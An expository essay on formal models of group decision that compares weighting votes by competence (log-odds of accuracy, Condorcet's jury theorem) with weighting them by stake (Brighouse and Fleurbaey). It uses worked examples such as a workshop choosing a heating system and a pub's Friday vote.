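# Weighting Votes by Competence or by Stake in Formal Models of Group Decision

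## Two ways to weight votes: by accuracy and by stake

A weighted majority rule decides between two options. Each person has a fixed number of votes, which may differ from person to person, and the option with more votes wins. Shareholders vote this way, with votes in proportion to their shares. Theorists of group decision have proposed two other grounds for unequal votes, competence and stake. On the first proposal, people who are more often right should have more votes. On the second, people should have more votes when the decision makes more difference to them. Each proposal has a mathematical result supporting it, but the two can lead to opposite weightings of the same people.

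Suppose five people who share a workshop have to choose between two heating systems. Two are heating engineers, but their leases end next month, so the choice will hardly affect them. The other three know little about heating and will work in the building for ten years. The engineers vote for one system and the other three for its rival. With one vote each, the three win. If votes are weighted by competence, the engineers may well win instead, and if they are weighted by stake, the three win by a much larger margin. Which result is best depends on what the five meant by their votes. They may all have been trying to work out which system is more reliable, and so better for everyone. Or one system may warm the front rooms and the other the back, and each person voted for the one that would warm their own room.

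### Votes, competence and stake

Call the options A and B. Let xᵢ be +1 if person i votes for A and −1 if person i votes for B, and let wᵢ be that person's number of votes, or weight. A wins if the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ is above zero, and B wins if it is below. Weights don't have to be whole numbers, and only their ratios matter, since doubling everyone's weight doesn't change the result. Each person must cast all their votes for the same option, as in Berndt Rasmussen's *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013).

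A voter's influence depends on how many votes everyone else has, as well as on their own. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) points out that someone with one vote who faces three people with two votes each can never change the result, because any two of the three hold four of the seven votes, a majority. Both of the rules below concern numbers of votes rather than influence.

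A person's competence, p, is the probability that their ballot is right about the question they are answering. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, anticipate the objection that nobody can measure competence. They answer that it can often be estimated from a track record, as with people who predict whether gold will rise or fall the next day. Where no record exists, experts can rate one another, and a statistical procedure can turn the ratings into estimates of p. Ratings are weaker evidence than a track record, since experts who share a mistake may rate each other highly. Berndt Rasmussen notes that p does not measure confidence. Someone who is always certain but right half the time has a p of 0.5.

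The competence rule weights each person's vote by the log-odds of p, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A person with p = 0.5 is as likely to be wrong as right, so the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At p = 0.6 the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds are 0.41, while at p = 0.9 the odds are 9 and the log-odds are 2.20. One person who is right nine times in ten therefore outweighs five people who are right six times in ten. Below p = 0.5 the log-odds are negative, so a vote from someone who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the other option.

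A person's stake, s, is how much difference the decision makes to their interests, whichever option is better for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use "interests" broadly, to mean something closer to how well a life goes than to money, and add that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a large stake in it. Berndt Rasmussen illustrates this with three friends who must decide whether to eat out or cook at home. Abby and Beth would do slightly better by eating out. Charlie is nearly broke, could not afford enough to eat at a restaurant, and has three times as much at stake as either friend. If votes are proportional to stakes, Charlie's three votes for staying in beat Abby and Beth's two for eating out.

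Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who knows the stakes may still need a vote, because a stake measures the strength of an interest but not its direction. A planner might know that a new road matters a great deal to the people along it without knowing how many of them want it.

### Judgment ballots and interest ballots

On a judgment ballot, a voter gives an opinion on a question that has the same answer for everybody, such as which heating system will break down less often. On an interest ballot, a voter indicates which option is better for them. Berndt Rasmussen draws the contrast by imagining that nobody makes a mistake. All the judgment ballots would then agree, but interest ballots could still differ, because people in the front rooms would still want a different system from people in the back rooms.

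In a common-goal model, one option is better for everyone, and each ballot is a voter's judgment about which option that is. In a private-interest model, each ballot shows only which option is better for that voter, and knowing one voter's interest doesn't help predict anyone else's.

Real ballots seldom specify which kind of answer voters should give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives presidential elections as an example of a badly defined question, since it could mean who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Until the question is clarified, it is unclear what would make a vote correct.

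The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued in 1994 that trouble also arises when some people vote for themselves and others for the common good. In Wolff's example, which Berndt Rasmussen restates, option X is better for 40% of voters and option Y for the other 60%. In each group, four voters in five correctly believe that Y serves the majority. The smaller group votes for X out of self-interest. Members of the larger group vote for whichever option they think serves the majority, and the fifth of them who are wrong give X another 12% of the vote. X therefore wins with 52%, even though most voters correctly believe that Y is better for the majority.

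Berndt Rasmussen replies that the errors cause the problem here, not the mixture of motives. If everybody votes their own interest and a fifth of the larger group misjudges it, X again gets 52%. If nobody errs, mixing motives is harmless. When everyone votes their own interest under stake-proportional weights, the option with the greater total benefit wins. If people then switch, one at a time, to voting for the common good, each switch either leaves the count unchanged or moves votes to the option that was already winning.

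That reply seems right when voters make no errors, but errors are the whole reason for weighting by competence. When voters do err, and some vote on what is good for the group while others vote on what is good for themselves, p has no single meaning. A p of 0.9 could measure how often a voter correctly judges the group's interest or how often the voter correctly judges only their own.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

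Judgment ballots have the older theory. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the result that now goes by the name of the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and whether one person is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with n and approaches 1. If m is the smallest possible majority, (n + 1)/2, the probability is

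P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n.

If three voters each have p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than any one member. For voters of the same competence, Berndt Rasmussen gives 0.733 for a group of nine and 0.846 for a group of twenty-five. If p is below one half, larger groups are more likely to be wrong.

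Independence is the difficult condition, because voters have often heard the same witnesses and read the same reports. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other's votes but does not make their errors independent. If a witness lies convincingly, most of a jury may go wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a far more believable condition, which requires independence only among cases that share the same evidence and other common influences. Some of that shared evidence will be misleading, though, and in those cases the typical voter does worse than chance. As long as voters' competence across circumstances tends to be above one half rather than below it, majorities in larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that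 they favor neither answer. The case for large groups over small ones is therefore more defensible than the claim that very large groups are infallible.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent, so it gives no reason for unequal votes. When competence varies, adding less competent voters can make a simple majority less accurate, which raises the question of whether more competent voters should have more votes.

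Similar results exist for interest ballots. If people are right more often than not about what is good for them, and some further conditions hold, a large majority will tend to find the option that is better for most voters. However, this result does not account for how much each person gains or loses.

### Where the two proposals came from

The proposal to give better judges more votes is older than the formula for doing it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill wanted nearly all adults to have a vote, but called giving everyone an equal voice "a totally different proposition". Since there was no national system of examinations, he suggested occupation as a rough test of intelligence. He thought a foreman was generally more intelligent than an ordinary labourer, and a banker probably more intelligent than a tradesman. Mill suggested that two or more votes might go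 to people who had practised what he considered a superior occupation for, say, three years, and to graduates and members of the liberal professions. He also wanted voluntary examinations, so that even the poorest person could earn extra votes, and rejected property as a qualification except as a temporary makeshift.

Many interpreters have taken Mill's plural voting scheme to be a temporary way of easing the transition to universal suffrage. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues against this reading, and Mill's text supports that argument well, since he calls equal voting "in principle wrong".

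Mill's scheme only partly fits the common-goal model. Mill wanted extra votes for the educated to guard against both ignorance among voters, which is a worry about judgment ballots, and "class legislation", in which a majority votes for its own interests. Mill also set a limit that has no counterpart in the log-odds formula. The educated must never have enough votes to outweigh the rest of the community, because they could then pass class legislation of their own. Mill confined the argument to joint concerns. If a matter concerns only one of two people, that person is entitled to decide, even if the other is much wiser.

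Brighouse, a philosopher, and Fleurbaey, an economist, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". Equal votes are then a special case, suitable for general elections in which everyone has roughly the same at stake. The principle also applies to who should vote, because leaving people out gives them a weight of zero. Berndt Rasmussen's example is the 2006 referendum on a congestion tax in Stockholm. About 53% of voters in the city approved the tax. Fourteen surrounding municipalities, where many people regularly drove into the city, held their own referendums, and about 60% of voters there opposed it. If all the votes had been counted together, about 52.5% would have been against the tax.

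Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme. They argue that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests and does not by itself make anyone want to advance them. In their view, experts should influence decisions by persuading others before the vote. But in a footnote they allow that giving the better informed more power may be acceptable where all voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know. Since Mill exempts purely private matters from his scheme, the remaining dispute is over the many decisions in which people share some interests but not others.

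### The two rules and what they assume

The rule for judgment ballots weights each person's vote by the log-odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the person's probability of being right. Shapley and Grofman report that these weights maximize the group's chance of choosing correctly when voters share a goal, their ballots are independent, and each option is equally likely beforehand to be the better one.

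The rule for interest ballots gives each person votes in proportion to their stake, s, with a separate set of weights for each pair of options. Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that if everyone correctly votes their own interest, the option with the greater total benefit wins. The rule requires a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. When voters can be mistaken, the goal is to maximize expected total benefit, which is the sum of everyone's gains and losses from the chosen option, averaged over the possibilities the ballots leave open.

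The first rule does not include stakes because a heating system that is better for all five people in the workshop is the better choice however much each person gains from it. The second does not include competence because each person is asked only what they themselves need, and is certain to be right about that.

Suppose each of the two engineers in the workshop is right about heating systems nine times in ten, each of the other three people is right six times in ten, and the choice matters four times as much to each of the three as to each engineer. The engineers together then have 4.39 votes to the others' 1.22 under log-odds weights, and 2 to 12 under stake-proportional weights.

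The choice between those two counts depends on what the group wants to maximize and what its members are reporting when they vote, which the weights alone don't show. The engineers have a good claim to their 4.39 votes if the ballot is about which boiler will last, but not if it is about which rooms to heat. These two questions are harder to answer for a hybrid rule, whose weights depend on both stake and competence, because p might refer to the voter's own interest or to everyone's.

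## A panel with one goal and members of unequal accuracy

The log-odds rule suits small groups whose members want the same outcome and differ only in how well they judge. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, give the example of a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. All three have the same objectives, but one may be better than the others at choosing how to achieve them. Shapley and Grofman found the rule independently, then learned that its mathematics already existed in work on pattern recognition and automata theory.

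### Deriving the weights

The derivation needs four assumptions. Before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be the better option. Choosing A by mistake is as bad as choosing B by mistake. Each person's probability p of being right is the same whichever option is better. Finally, the votes are independent given which option is better, so if you knew the better option, learning one person's vote would not help you predict another's.

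Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds that A is better once the ballots are in:

P(A | ballots) / P(B | ballots) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(ballots | A) / P(ballots | B)]

P(A) is the probability, before the vote, that A is better, and P(ballots | A) is the probability of getting exactly these ballots if A is better. The first fraction on the right equals 1, because the options start out equally likely. Independence splits the second into a product with one factor for each person. Someone with competence p votes for A with probability p if A is better and with probability 1 − p if B is better, so a vote for A multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). A vote for B multiplies them by (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

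ln [P(A | ballots) / P(B | ballots)] = Σ xᵢ · ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The right-hand side is the vote count weighted by log-odds. It is positive exactly when A is more likely than B to be the better option. A group that uses these weights therefore chooses the option more likely to be better, whatever the ballots, so no other rule can give it a higher chance of being right.

Independence matters most here because it gives each person a separate factor that depends only on that person's p. A person's weight therefore doesn't depend on how many others are on the panel or how accurate they are, a result Shapley and Grofman call "quite counterintuitive." A panel can set each member's weight once and keep it when others join or leave.

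### A panel of five

Shapley and Grofman's main example is a panel with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The two engineers and three other people in the workshop would form such a panel if they voted on which heating system is more reliable. The panel is right 90% of the time if it follows one of its two best members, 87.7% of the time if it uses simple majority voting, and 92.7% of the time if it uses the weighted rule.

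Under log-odds weights, the two experts have a combined weight of 4.39 and the other three members 1.22, so the experts decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the other three decides. That majority is right with probability 0.648.

| Experts | Probability | Chance that the weighted rule is right | Chance that simple majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
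| Both right | 0.81 | 1 | 0.936 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Both wrong | 0.01 | 0 | 0.216 |
| Overall | | 0.927 | 0.877 |

The two rules give different results only when the experts agree and all three other members oppose them. This happens with the experts right in 5.2% of all decisions and with the experts wrong in 0.2%, so in these cases the experts are 24 times as likely to be right as wrong. The weights match these odds, because the experts' combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the others' 1.22 by about 3.18, the logarithm of 24. The weighted rule is also more accurate than a single expert, because the weaker members never outvote two experts who agree, and they break ties between the experts better than a coin toss would.

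The panel doesn't need exact weights, because giving each expert two votes and each of the others one would produce the same winner every time. If the weaker members have a competence of 0.6, that rule remains the best one for any expert competence above about 0.65, so an organizer who estimates the experts' competence at 0.8 when it is 0.9 loses no accuracy.

A small change in competence can change the best rule. In a panel of three with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the log-odds weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third member outweighs the other two together and so decides alone, with a 70% chance of being right, compared with 67.3% under simple majority. If the first member's competence rises to 0.65, that member's weight rises to 0.62. Any two members now outweigh the remaining one, so the best rule is simple majority, which is right 71.9% of the time. The third member can no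 longer decide alone and the second now has a say, although neither's weight has changed. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* gives general conditions under which the best rule is simple majority, following one expert, or something in between.

### Coin-tossers, contrarians and near-certain experts

A vote from someone with a p of 0.5 has zero weight because it multiplies the odds by 1. The weight is negative when p is below 0.5, so a vote for A from someone with a p of 0.3 is as good a reason to choose B as a vote for B from someone with a p of 0.7.

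Counting a person's vote against the option they voted for would be hard to defend in most institutions. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (2006) attributes such "strong discrimination" to the purely epistemic aim of reaching a correct decision, regardless of whether the procedure is fair. A practical objection is that people who learn they are usually wrong can change their minds, and a negative weight would then penalize them for improving.

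A member's weight grows without limit as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99 the log-odds are 4.60, which lets one member outvote eleven with p = 0.6, and at p = 0.999 they are 6.91. Someone who is never wrong should decide alone, however many people disagree. The weights are most sensitive to errors in measuring competence in this range. A member with p = 0.99 has a better than one-in-three chance of making a hundred decisions without an error, so a perfect record of that length is weak evidence for a weight of 6.91 rather than 4.60.

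### Why stakes drop out

Stakes are missing from the derivation because it aims only to maximize the chance of a correct choice. Suppose the group instead wants to maximize expected total benefit, and that its members have unequal stakes. In a common-goal model, if A is better, everyone gains from A, and if B is better, everyone loses from A. Let S be the sum of all the members' stakes. The expected total benefit of choosing A instead of B is then

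S × P(A | ballots) − S × P(B | ballots)

S is positive, so this is above zero whenever A is the more likely option, regardless of how the members' stakes differ. The stakes in the workshop total 14 units, and all of them depend on choosing the more reliable system. The engineers should keep their 4.39 votes even though only two of the 14 units are theirs. Larger stakes might be a reason to spend longer on the decision or pay for better advice, but not to give anyone more votes.

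*Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* likewise states that, for experts who share a system of norms, maximizing the probability of the correct choice is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. The equivalence depends on everyone gaining from the same option. If even one person would gain from the other, their stake no longer goes into the common total S, and the calculation above doesn't hold.

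### Unequal errors and uneven priors

People who share a goal may still agree that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Jurors may all want a correct verdict and also agree that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Or they may know before anyone votes that one option is much more likely to be right. Let r be the prior probability that A is better, C_A the total cost of wrongly choosing A, and C_B the total cost of wrongly choosing B. The group should then choose A when

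Σ xᵢ · ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) > ln(C_A/C_B) + ln((1 − r)/r)

The personal weights on the left haven't changed. The priors and costs only change the threshold on the right, from zero to a value that the weighted vote for A has to exceed. If members' losses depend on which mistake the group makes, their stakes also affect this threshold, but only through the totals C_A and C_B.

Suppose the panel of five is a jury, A is conviction, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as wrongful acquittal. The threshold is ln 10, or 2.30. If both experts vote to convict, the count is at least 3.18, so the panel convicts even if the other three vote to acquit. If either expert votes to acquit, the count is at most 1.22, so the panel acquits. If wrongful conviction is instead a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 4.61, and conviction requires the votes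 of both experts and at least two of the others.

A prior probability works like an extra vote. If one patient in ten has the condition a medical panel is looking for, the threshold for diagnosing it is ln 9, or 2.20. A member with a p of 0.9 has the same weight, so the prior acts like a sixth panelist of that competence who always votes against the diagnosis.

When all members are equally competent, the threshold amounts to a special majority. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) shows how the best special majority depends on the prior bias toward the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. Under the formula above, if everyone has a p of 0.6 and the threshold is 2.30, A needs about 2.8 votes more than half, whatever the size of the group. That means 9 votes out of 11, or 82%, but only 54 out of 101, or 53%. A fixed two-thirds requirement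 therefore can't be the best rule for committees of every size, at least if their members' errors are independent.

Competence may depend on which option is better. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives the example of a physician who relies on a test that tends to over-diagnose a condition, and who therefore identifies most of the patients who have it but wrongly diagnoses many who don't. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extended the theory to cover such cases, along with uneven priors and costs. Suppose the physician is right about 95% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones. A vote that the patient is sick then adds ln(0.95/0.30), or 1.15, to the count for that diagnosis, while a vote that the patient is healthy subtracts ln(0.70/0.05), or 2.64. The "healthy"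 vote is stronger evidence because the physician rarely misses the condition. The same rule can be written with a single weight for the physician, the average of these two amounts, which is 1.90, and a correction to the threshold. Unlike priors and costs, which change only the threshold, this kind of asymmetry also changes the weight.

### Weights without agreement on values

Jurors might accept all of this and still disagree about how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. Dietrich's 2006 paper shows that they can nevertheless agree on their members' weights. It replaces the goal of maximizing expected utility with a weaker axiom, Epistemic Monotonicity. If a group chooses A after one set of ballots, the axiom requires it to choose A after any other set that makes A at least as likely to be correct.

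The axiom compares probabilities, so it might seem to need a prior. It doesn't, because for a given prior r, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | ballots) = r / (r + (1 − r)/L)

where L is the probability of the ballots if A is better divided by their probability if B is better. For any r between 0 and 1, the result rises with L. People with different priors will disagree about how likely A is, but they will agree on which of two sets of ballots supports A more strongly.

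Dietrich proves that a rule satisfies the axiom if and only if it chooses A whenever L is above some threshold. With independent ballots, these are exactly the rules that use log-odds weights (or the two-valued version, for people like the physician) with any threshold. Choosing the threshold requires a prior and a view of how bad each kind of error would be. The jurors can therefore settle how much each person's opinion should count and argue about the standard of proof separately. They must still agree on one another's competence, which may be no easier than agreeing on the standard of proof.

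### When honest voting is rational

So far, each voter has honestly reported their opinion. But even voters who share a goal may have reason to vote against their own opinion, because a vote matters only when it changes the result, and the fact that it would change the result may itself be evidence about which option is better.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that when a panel with a shared goal uses the optimal weights and threshold, no member or group of members can improve the decision by voting against their own opinions. If some members planned to vote dishonestly, the decision would still depend on the members' opinions in a fixed way. The plan would therefore have the same effect as applying a different rule to honest votes, and no rule does better than the optimal one.

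When votes count equally, a group can do worse if its members all vote honestly. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, a committee has two members, only one of whom is always right, and A wins if they disagree. The fallible member should always vote for B, whatever they believe. The committee is then always right because its decision matches the other member's vote. If that member votes for A, the two disagree and A wins, and if that member votes for B, both votes go to B.

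This can also take coordination. Suppose a committee has three members, two of whom are each right two-thirds of the time and one of whom is always right, and the options are symmetric. If everyone votes honestly, simple majority is right with probability 8/9, and no member can improve on that alone. But if one of the weaker members always votes for A and the other always votes for B, the third member's vote decides the outcome and the committee is always right.

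Two results limit the problem. First, if priors, costs and competences are all symmetric between the options, honest voting is an equilibrium (no single member can do better by switching) under any rule that treats the options alike and never penalizes an option for gaining a vote, such as simple majority with an odd number of voters. Second, if a committee has to use equal votes, perhaps to keep ballots secret, the best number of votes to require for A is the same whether members vote honestly, strategically or in a mixture of the two. This second result can fail when members have more than two possible levels of confidence but only two ways to vote.

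A committee can lose little accuracy by giving up weights. In another of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, two members have a p of 0.65, three have a p of 0.8, and one option has a prior probability of 0.6. The optimal weighted rule is right 90.2% of the time, while simple majority is right 89.0% of the time with honest voting and 89.6% with strategic voting. If the two weaker members may also abstain, and do so when they hold one particular opinion, simple majority reaches 90.2%, because occasional abstention works like half a vote, which is the weight these two should have. A committee like this one might reasonably accept an error rate about one percentage point higher in exchange for equal votes.

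These results assume that members care only about the group's decision. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, notes that judges may value voting sincerely more than the verdict, perhaps because of a professional vow. The proof for weighted voting also requires weights that match the members' real competences. A member who thinks the panel has overrated a colleague may again see a reason to vote tactically.

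### When ballots depend on one another

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Shapley and Grofman show that when it does, the best rule can be far from a weighted majority. In their first example, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has bribed or deceived that person, and nobody knows which one. The other two are each right with probability r, independently. If all three agree, they must be wrong. The best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority but reject a unanimous vote, which no set of weights can do.

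With r at 0.9, each voter has an overall competence of 0.6. Simple majority is right 81% of the time, and reversing unanimous votes raises that to 82%. Three independent voters with the same competence would reach 64.8%. Dependence helps here because when one voter is wrong, the others are more likely to be right.

Shapley and Grofman then put nine voters into three independent districts, each like the group of three above. With r again at 0.9, a simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority in each district and then a majority of the districts gives 90.5%, even though all nine voters are equally competent. If r falls to 0.75, each voter's competence is 0.5, so log-odds weights would give every voter zero. One district of three voting alone is then right 56.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for all nine together.

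For ordinary committees, where people are more likely to share mistakes than to offset them, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the members into blocs. Ballots may depend on one another within a bloc but not across blocs. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how often that rule is right, and weights the bloc by the log-odds of that figure. Suppose six people who are each right with probability 0.6 disagree with one expert who is right with probability 0.9. If the six judge independently, their combined weight is 2.43 against the expert's 2.20, so they should win. If all six took their opinion from the same newspaper, that shared opinion should have a weight of only 0.41.

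Dietrich (2008) raises a more general objection to Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies equally to weights. He argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of the theorem's conditions, competence and independence. If the probabilities refer to one particular trial, with its evidence, its deliberation and even the temperature of the courtroom held fixed, nothing is left that could make the jurors err together, so independence is plausible. But nobody can know whether the jurors are competent on that trial. An innocent defendant may have confessed to protect the real murderer, in which case most jurors will be wrong, and nobody could discover this without finding out who did it. If the probabilities instead refer to all trials of this kind, jurors are probably right more often than not, because most evidence isn't misleading, but the evidence they share makes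 their errors coincide.

A track record has the same limitation. It measures how often someone is right across many cases, but experts' errors are independent, if at all, only within a single case. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of cases and misleading in 10%, and that each of the two experts is right 98% of the time when it is sound and 18% when it is misleading. Both then have a track record of 0.9. If their errors were independent, their agreement would make them 81 times as likely to be right as wrong. They are only about 13 times as likely, because misleading evidence accounts for most of the cases in which both are wrong. Together they should have 2.55 votes, but the formula gives them 4.39.

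That correction doesn't change who wins in the panel of five when the threshold is zero, but it can on the jury that considers wrongful conviction ten times as bad as wrongful acquittal. If the experts vote to convict and the other three, whose errors are independent, vote to acquit, the correction lowers the count from 3.18 to 1.34, below the threshold of 2.30. When voters share errors, log-odds weights count the same evidence more than once, which does the most harm where a group demands strong evidence. Dietrich's 2006 theorem has a version for dependent ballots, which compares the probability of the whole set of ballots under each option, but Dietrich concedes that these joint probabilities are hard to specify in practice.

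### When nobody knows the competences

Many groups have no record of their members' past accuracy, but they can ask members for probabilities instead of votes. Dietrich's 2006 paper shows that if the reported probabilities are well calibrated and independent, the group can add up their log-odds without knowing anyone's competence. If three people give A probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the options start out equally likely, the log-odds add up to 0.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72 that A is better. When the prior is uneven, every report already includes it, so the sum of n reports counts it n times, and the group must adjust the threshold to remove the n − 1 extra counts.

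Calibration means that when a person says A is 80% likely to be better, A is better in 80% of those cases. Dietrich calls calibration and independence "tough assumptions", and calibration is a lot to expect of people who have never had their forecasts checked. Overconfident members would give themselves more voting weight than their accuracy justifies.

In *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, Manfredi (2026) proposes testing people on the subject just before they vote. Each participant writes a few multiple-choice questions. Other participants rate these for relevance, clarity, bias, accuracy and difficulty, and the organizers discard those with low ratings. Everyone then answers a short set of questions that they neither wrote nor reviewed. A wrong answer loses a fraction of a mark, so guessing gains nothing on average, and a minimum score keeps everyone above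 zero. The organizers then convert each score into a voting weight and count the votes.

Manfredi considers three conversions: the score itself, a power of the score, and a modified log-odds formula, ln((s + ε)/(1 − s + ε)), where s here is the score as a share of the maximum and ε is a small positive number. Adding ε caps the weights. The paper's calculations set ε at 0.01, which limits each person to 4.62 votes, about as many as the ordinary formula gives someone with a p of 0.99.

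The main analytical result concerns the average vote. Score each ballot +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so that a person with competence p contributes 2p − 1 on average. Let w(p) be the weight given to someone with competence p, scaled so that the average weight in the population is 1. Then

average of w(p) · (2p − 1) = average of (2p − 1) + covariance of w(p) with 2p − 1

If competence varies among members, and their weights are bounded, not all equal, and never fall as competence rises, then weight and competence have a positive covariance. The weighted average of competence is therefore higher than the unweighted average.

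A higher average doesn't guarantee more accurate decisions, as Manfredi acknowledges, because concentrating votes on a few people makes the result depend more on luck. Suppose five people in a group of 500 each have a 0.65 chance of being right and the rest have a 0.6 chance. Giving all the votes to the five raises the average from about 0.2 to 0.3 but cuts the chance of a correct decision from almost 100% to 76%. Manfredi shows that, for large groups, accuracy improves if the average rises by a larger proportion than the standard deviation of the weighted votes. In calculations for 501 voters and a ten-question test, weighting helped most when average competence was near 0.5, where equal votes do badly, and log-odds weights helped more than plain scores. The calculations used a formula for large groups and did not simulate people writing, reviewing and answering questions.

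A ten-question test is also a rough measure. Someone who knows the answer to 70% of such questions will get between five and nine right more than 90% of the time. If the organizers used the share of right answers as p, those scores would give this person a log-odds weight between 0, the weight of a coin toss, and 2.20, the weight of an expert in the panel of five.

The penalty for wrong answers causes another problem for the log-odds version. With four choices per question, someone who answers half the questions correctly scores one-third, which the formula converts to a weight of about −0.68. Yet this person did twice as well as someone guessing at random, and nothing in the result suggests that they would usually be wrong about the decision itself. Manfredi's argument that the weights approach the optimal ones assumes that scores converge on p as the test gets longer, and with this scoring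 they generally won't. Manfredi recommends the other two conversions for groups that want to keep everyone's influence positive, but those conversions give up the connection with the optimal rule.

Manfredi leaves strategic behavior for later work, including participants writing or approving questions that favor their own side. Panel members who share a goal and know how well they judge would have no reason to do this, since each would want the better judges to have more votes. The temptation arises when members overrate themselves or have different interests.

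## A vote in which a minority has much more at stake

Panel members who share a goal can ignore their stakes because the option that is better for one is better for all, but people with different interests can't. Berndt Rasmussen gives the example of a pub with a single screen, whose customers vote on three questions about the following Friday: whether to show golf or football, whether to charge an entrance fee in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. The customers form three groups of about equal size: one desperately wants to watch the football, another is strictly against entrance fees, and the third is allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two groups slightly prefer the opposite. With one vote each, the customers choose golf, an entrance fee and smoking, and nobody comes on Friday.

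Suppose each of the three groups has 30 customers, and each customer has a stake of 5 in their own group's question and 1 in each of the other two. With equal votes, the group that cares most about a question loses it by 60 to 30. If every result were reversed, all 90 customers would be 3 units better off, since each would gain 5 on their own group's question and lose 1 on each of the others. If votes are proportional to stakes, the group that cares most has 150 votes against 60, and every result is reversed.

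Stake-proportional votes protect a minority only when its total stake is larger than the majority's. If each person's larger stake were 1.5 instead of 5, the minority would have 45 votes against 60 and would lose every question. Each customer would be better off that way, because they would get their way on two questions worth 2 units in total and lose one worth 1.5.

### The theorem and its proof

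Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this works for any two options and any distribution of stakes. Let uᵢ(A) and uᵢ(B) measure, on a common scale, how well off person i would be under each option. The person's stake is then

sᵢ = |uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)|

If each person casts sᵢ votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the greater total benefit wins.

To see why, take someone who is better off with A. Their vote, xᵢ, is +1, so the product sᵢxᵢ is the amount they would gain from A. For someone who is better off with B, xᵢ is −1, which turns the stake into the amount they would lose from A. In both cases sᵢxᵢ equals uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B). Adding up over everyone gives

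Σ sᵢxᵢ = Σ uᵢ(A) − Σ uᵢ(B)

The left side is the weighted vote count, and the right side is the difference in total benefit. A therefore wins exactly when its total benefit is higher. If the totals are equal, the vote is tied and either option is acceptable.

This proof doesn't involve probabilities. Stake-proportional weights always select the option with the greater total benefit, whereas log-odds weights give a panel its best chance of being right but can still lead it to the wrong answer. The proof also doesn't require votes to be independent. Votes from neighbors who tend to want the same thing still count in full, because each represents a separate gain or loss, such as the loss of a view. Two experts who rely on the same newspaper, however, give the panel only one piece of evidence between them.

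The proof requires everyone with a stake to vote. If someone abstains, their gain or loss disappears from the left side of the equation but not from the right. But under equal votes, abstention can help. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a 40% minority with high stakes facing a 60% majority with low stakes. If the whole minority votes, it wins once turnout among the majority falls below two-thirds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give trustees the votes of people who can't represent their own interests, such as those with severe cognitive disabilities.

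Once the weights are set, voters choosing between two options have no reason to vote dishonestly, because voting against their own interests can only help the option that is worse for them. But if the weights depend on how much people say they have at stake, people can gain votes by exaggerating. Berndt Rasmussen suggests relying instead on general research into how policies affect groups such as the unemployed or small business owners.

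### Giving priority to the worse off

Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the theorem in a form that can also favor people who are badly off. Before comparing the options, they apply a function f to each person's level of well-being. The function is concave, which means that it rises more and more slowly, so that the same gain counts for less the better off a person already is. The stake becomes

sᵢ = |f(uᵢ(A)) − f(uᵢ(B))|

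If f always rises with well-being, people still vote the same way, and the proof works with f(uᵢ) in place of uᵢ. The winner is then the option with the greater sum of f(uᵢ).

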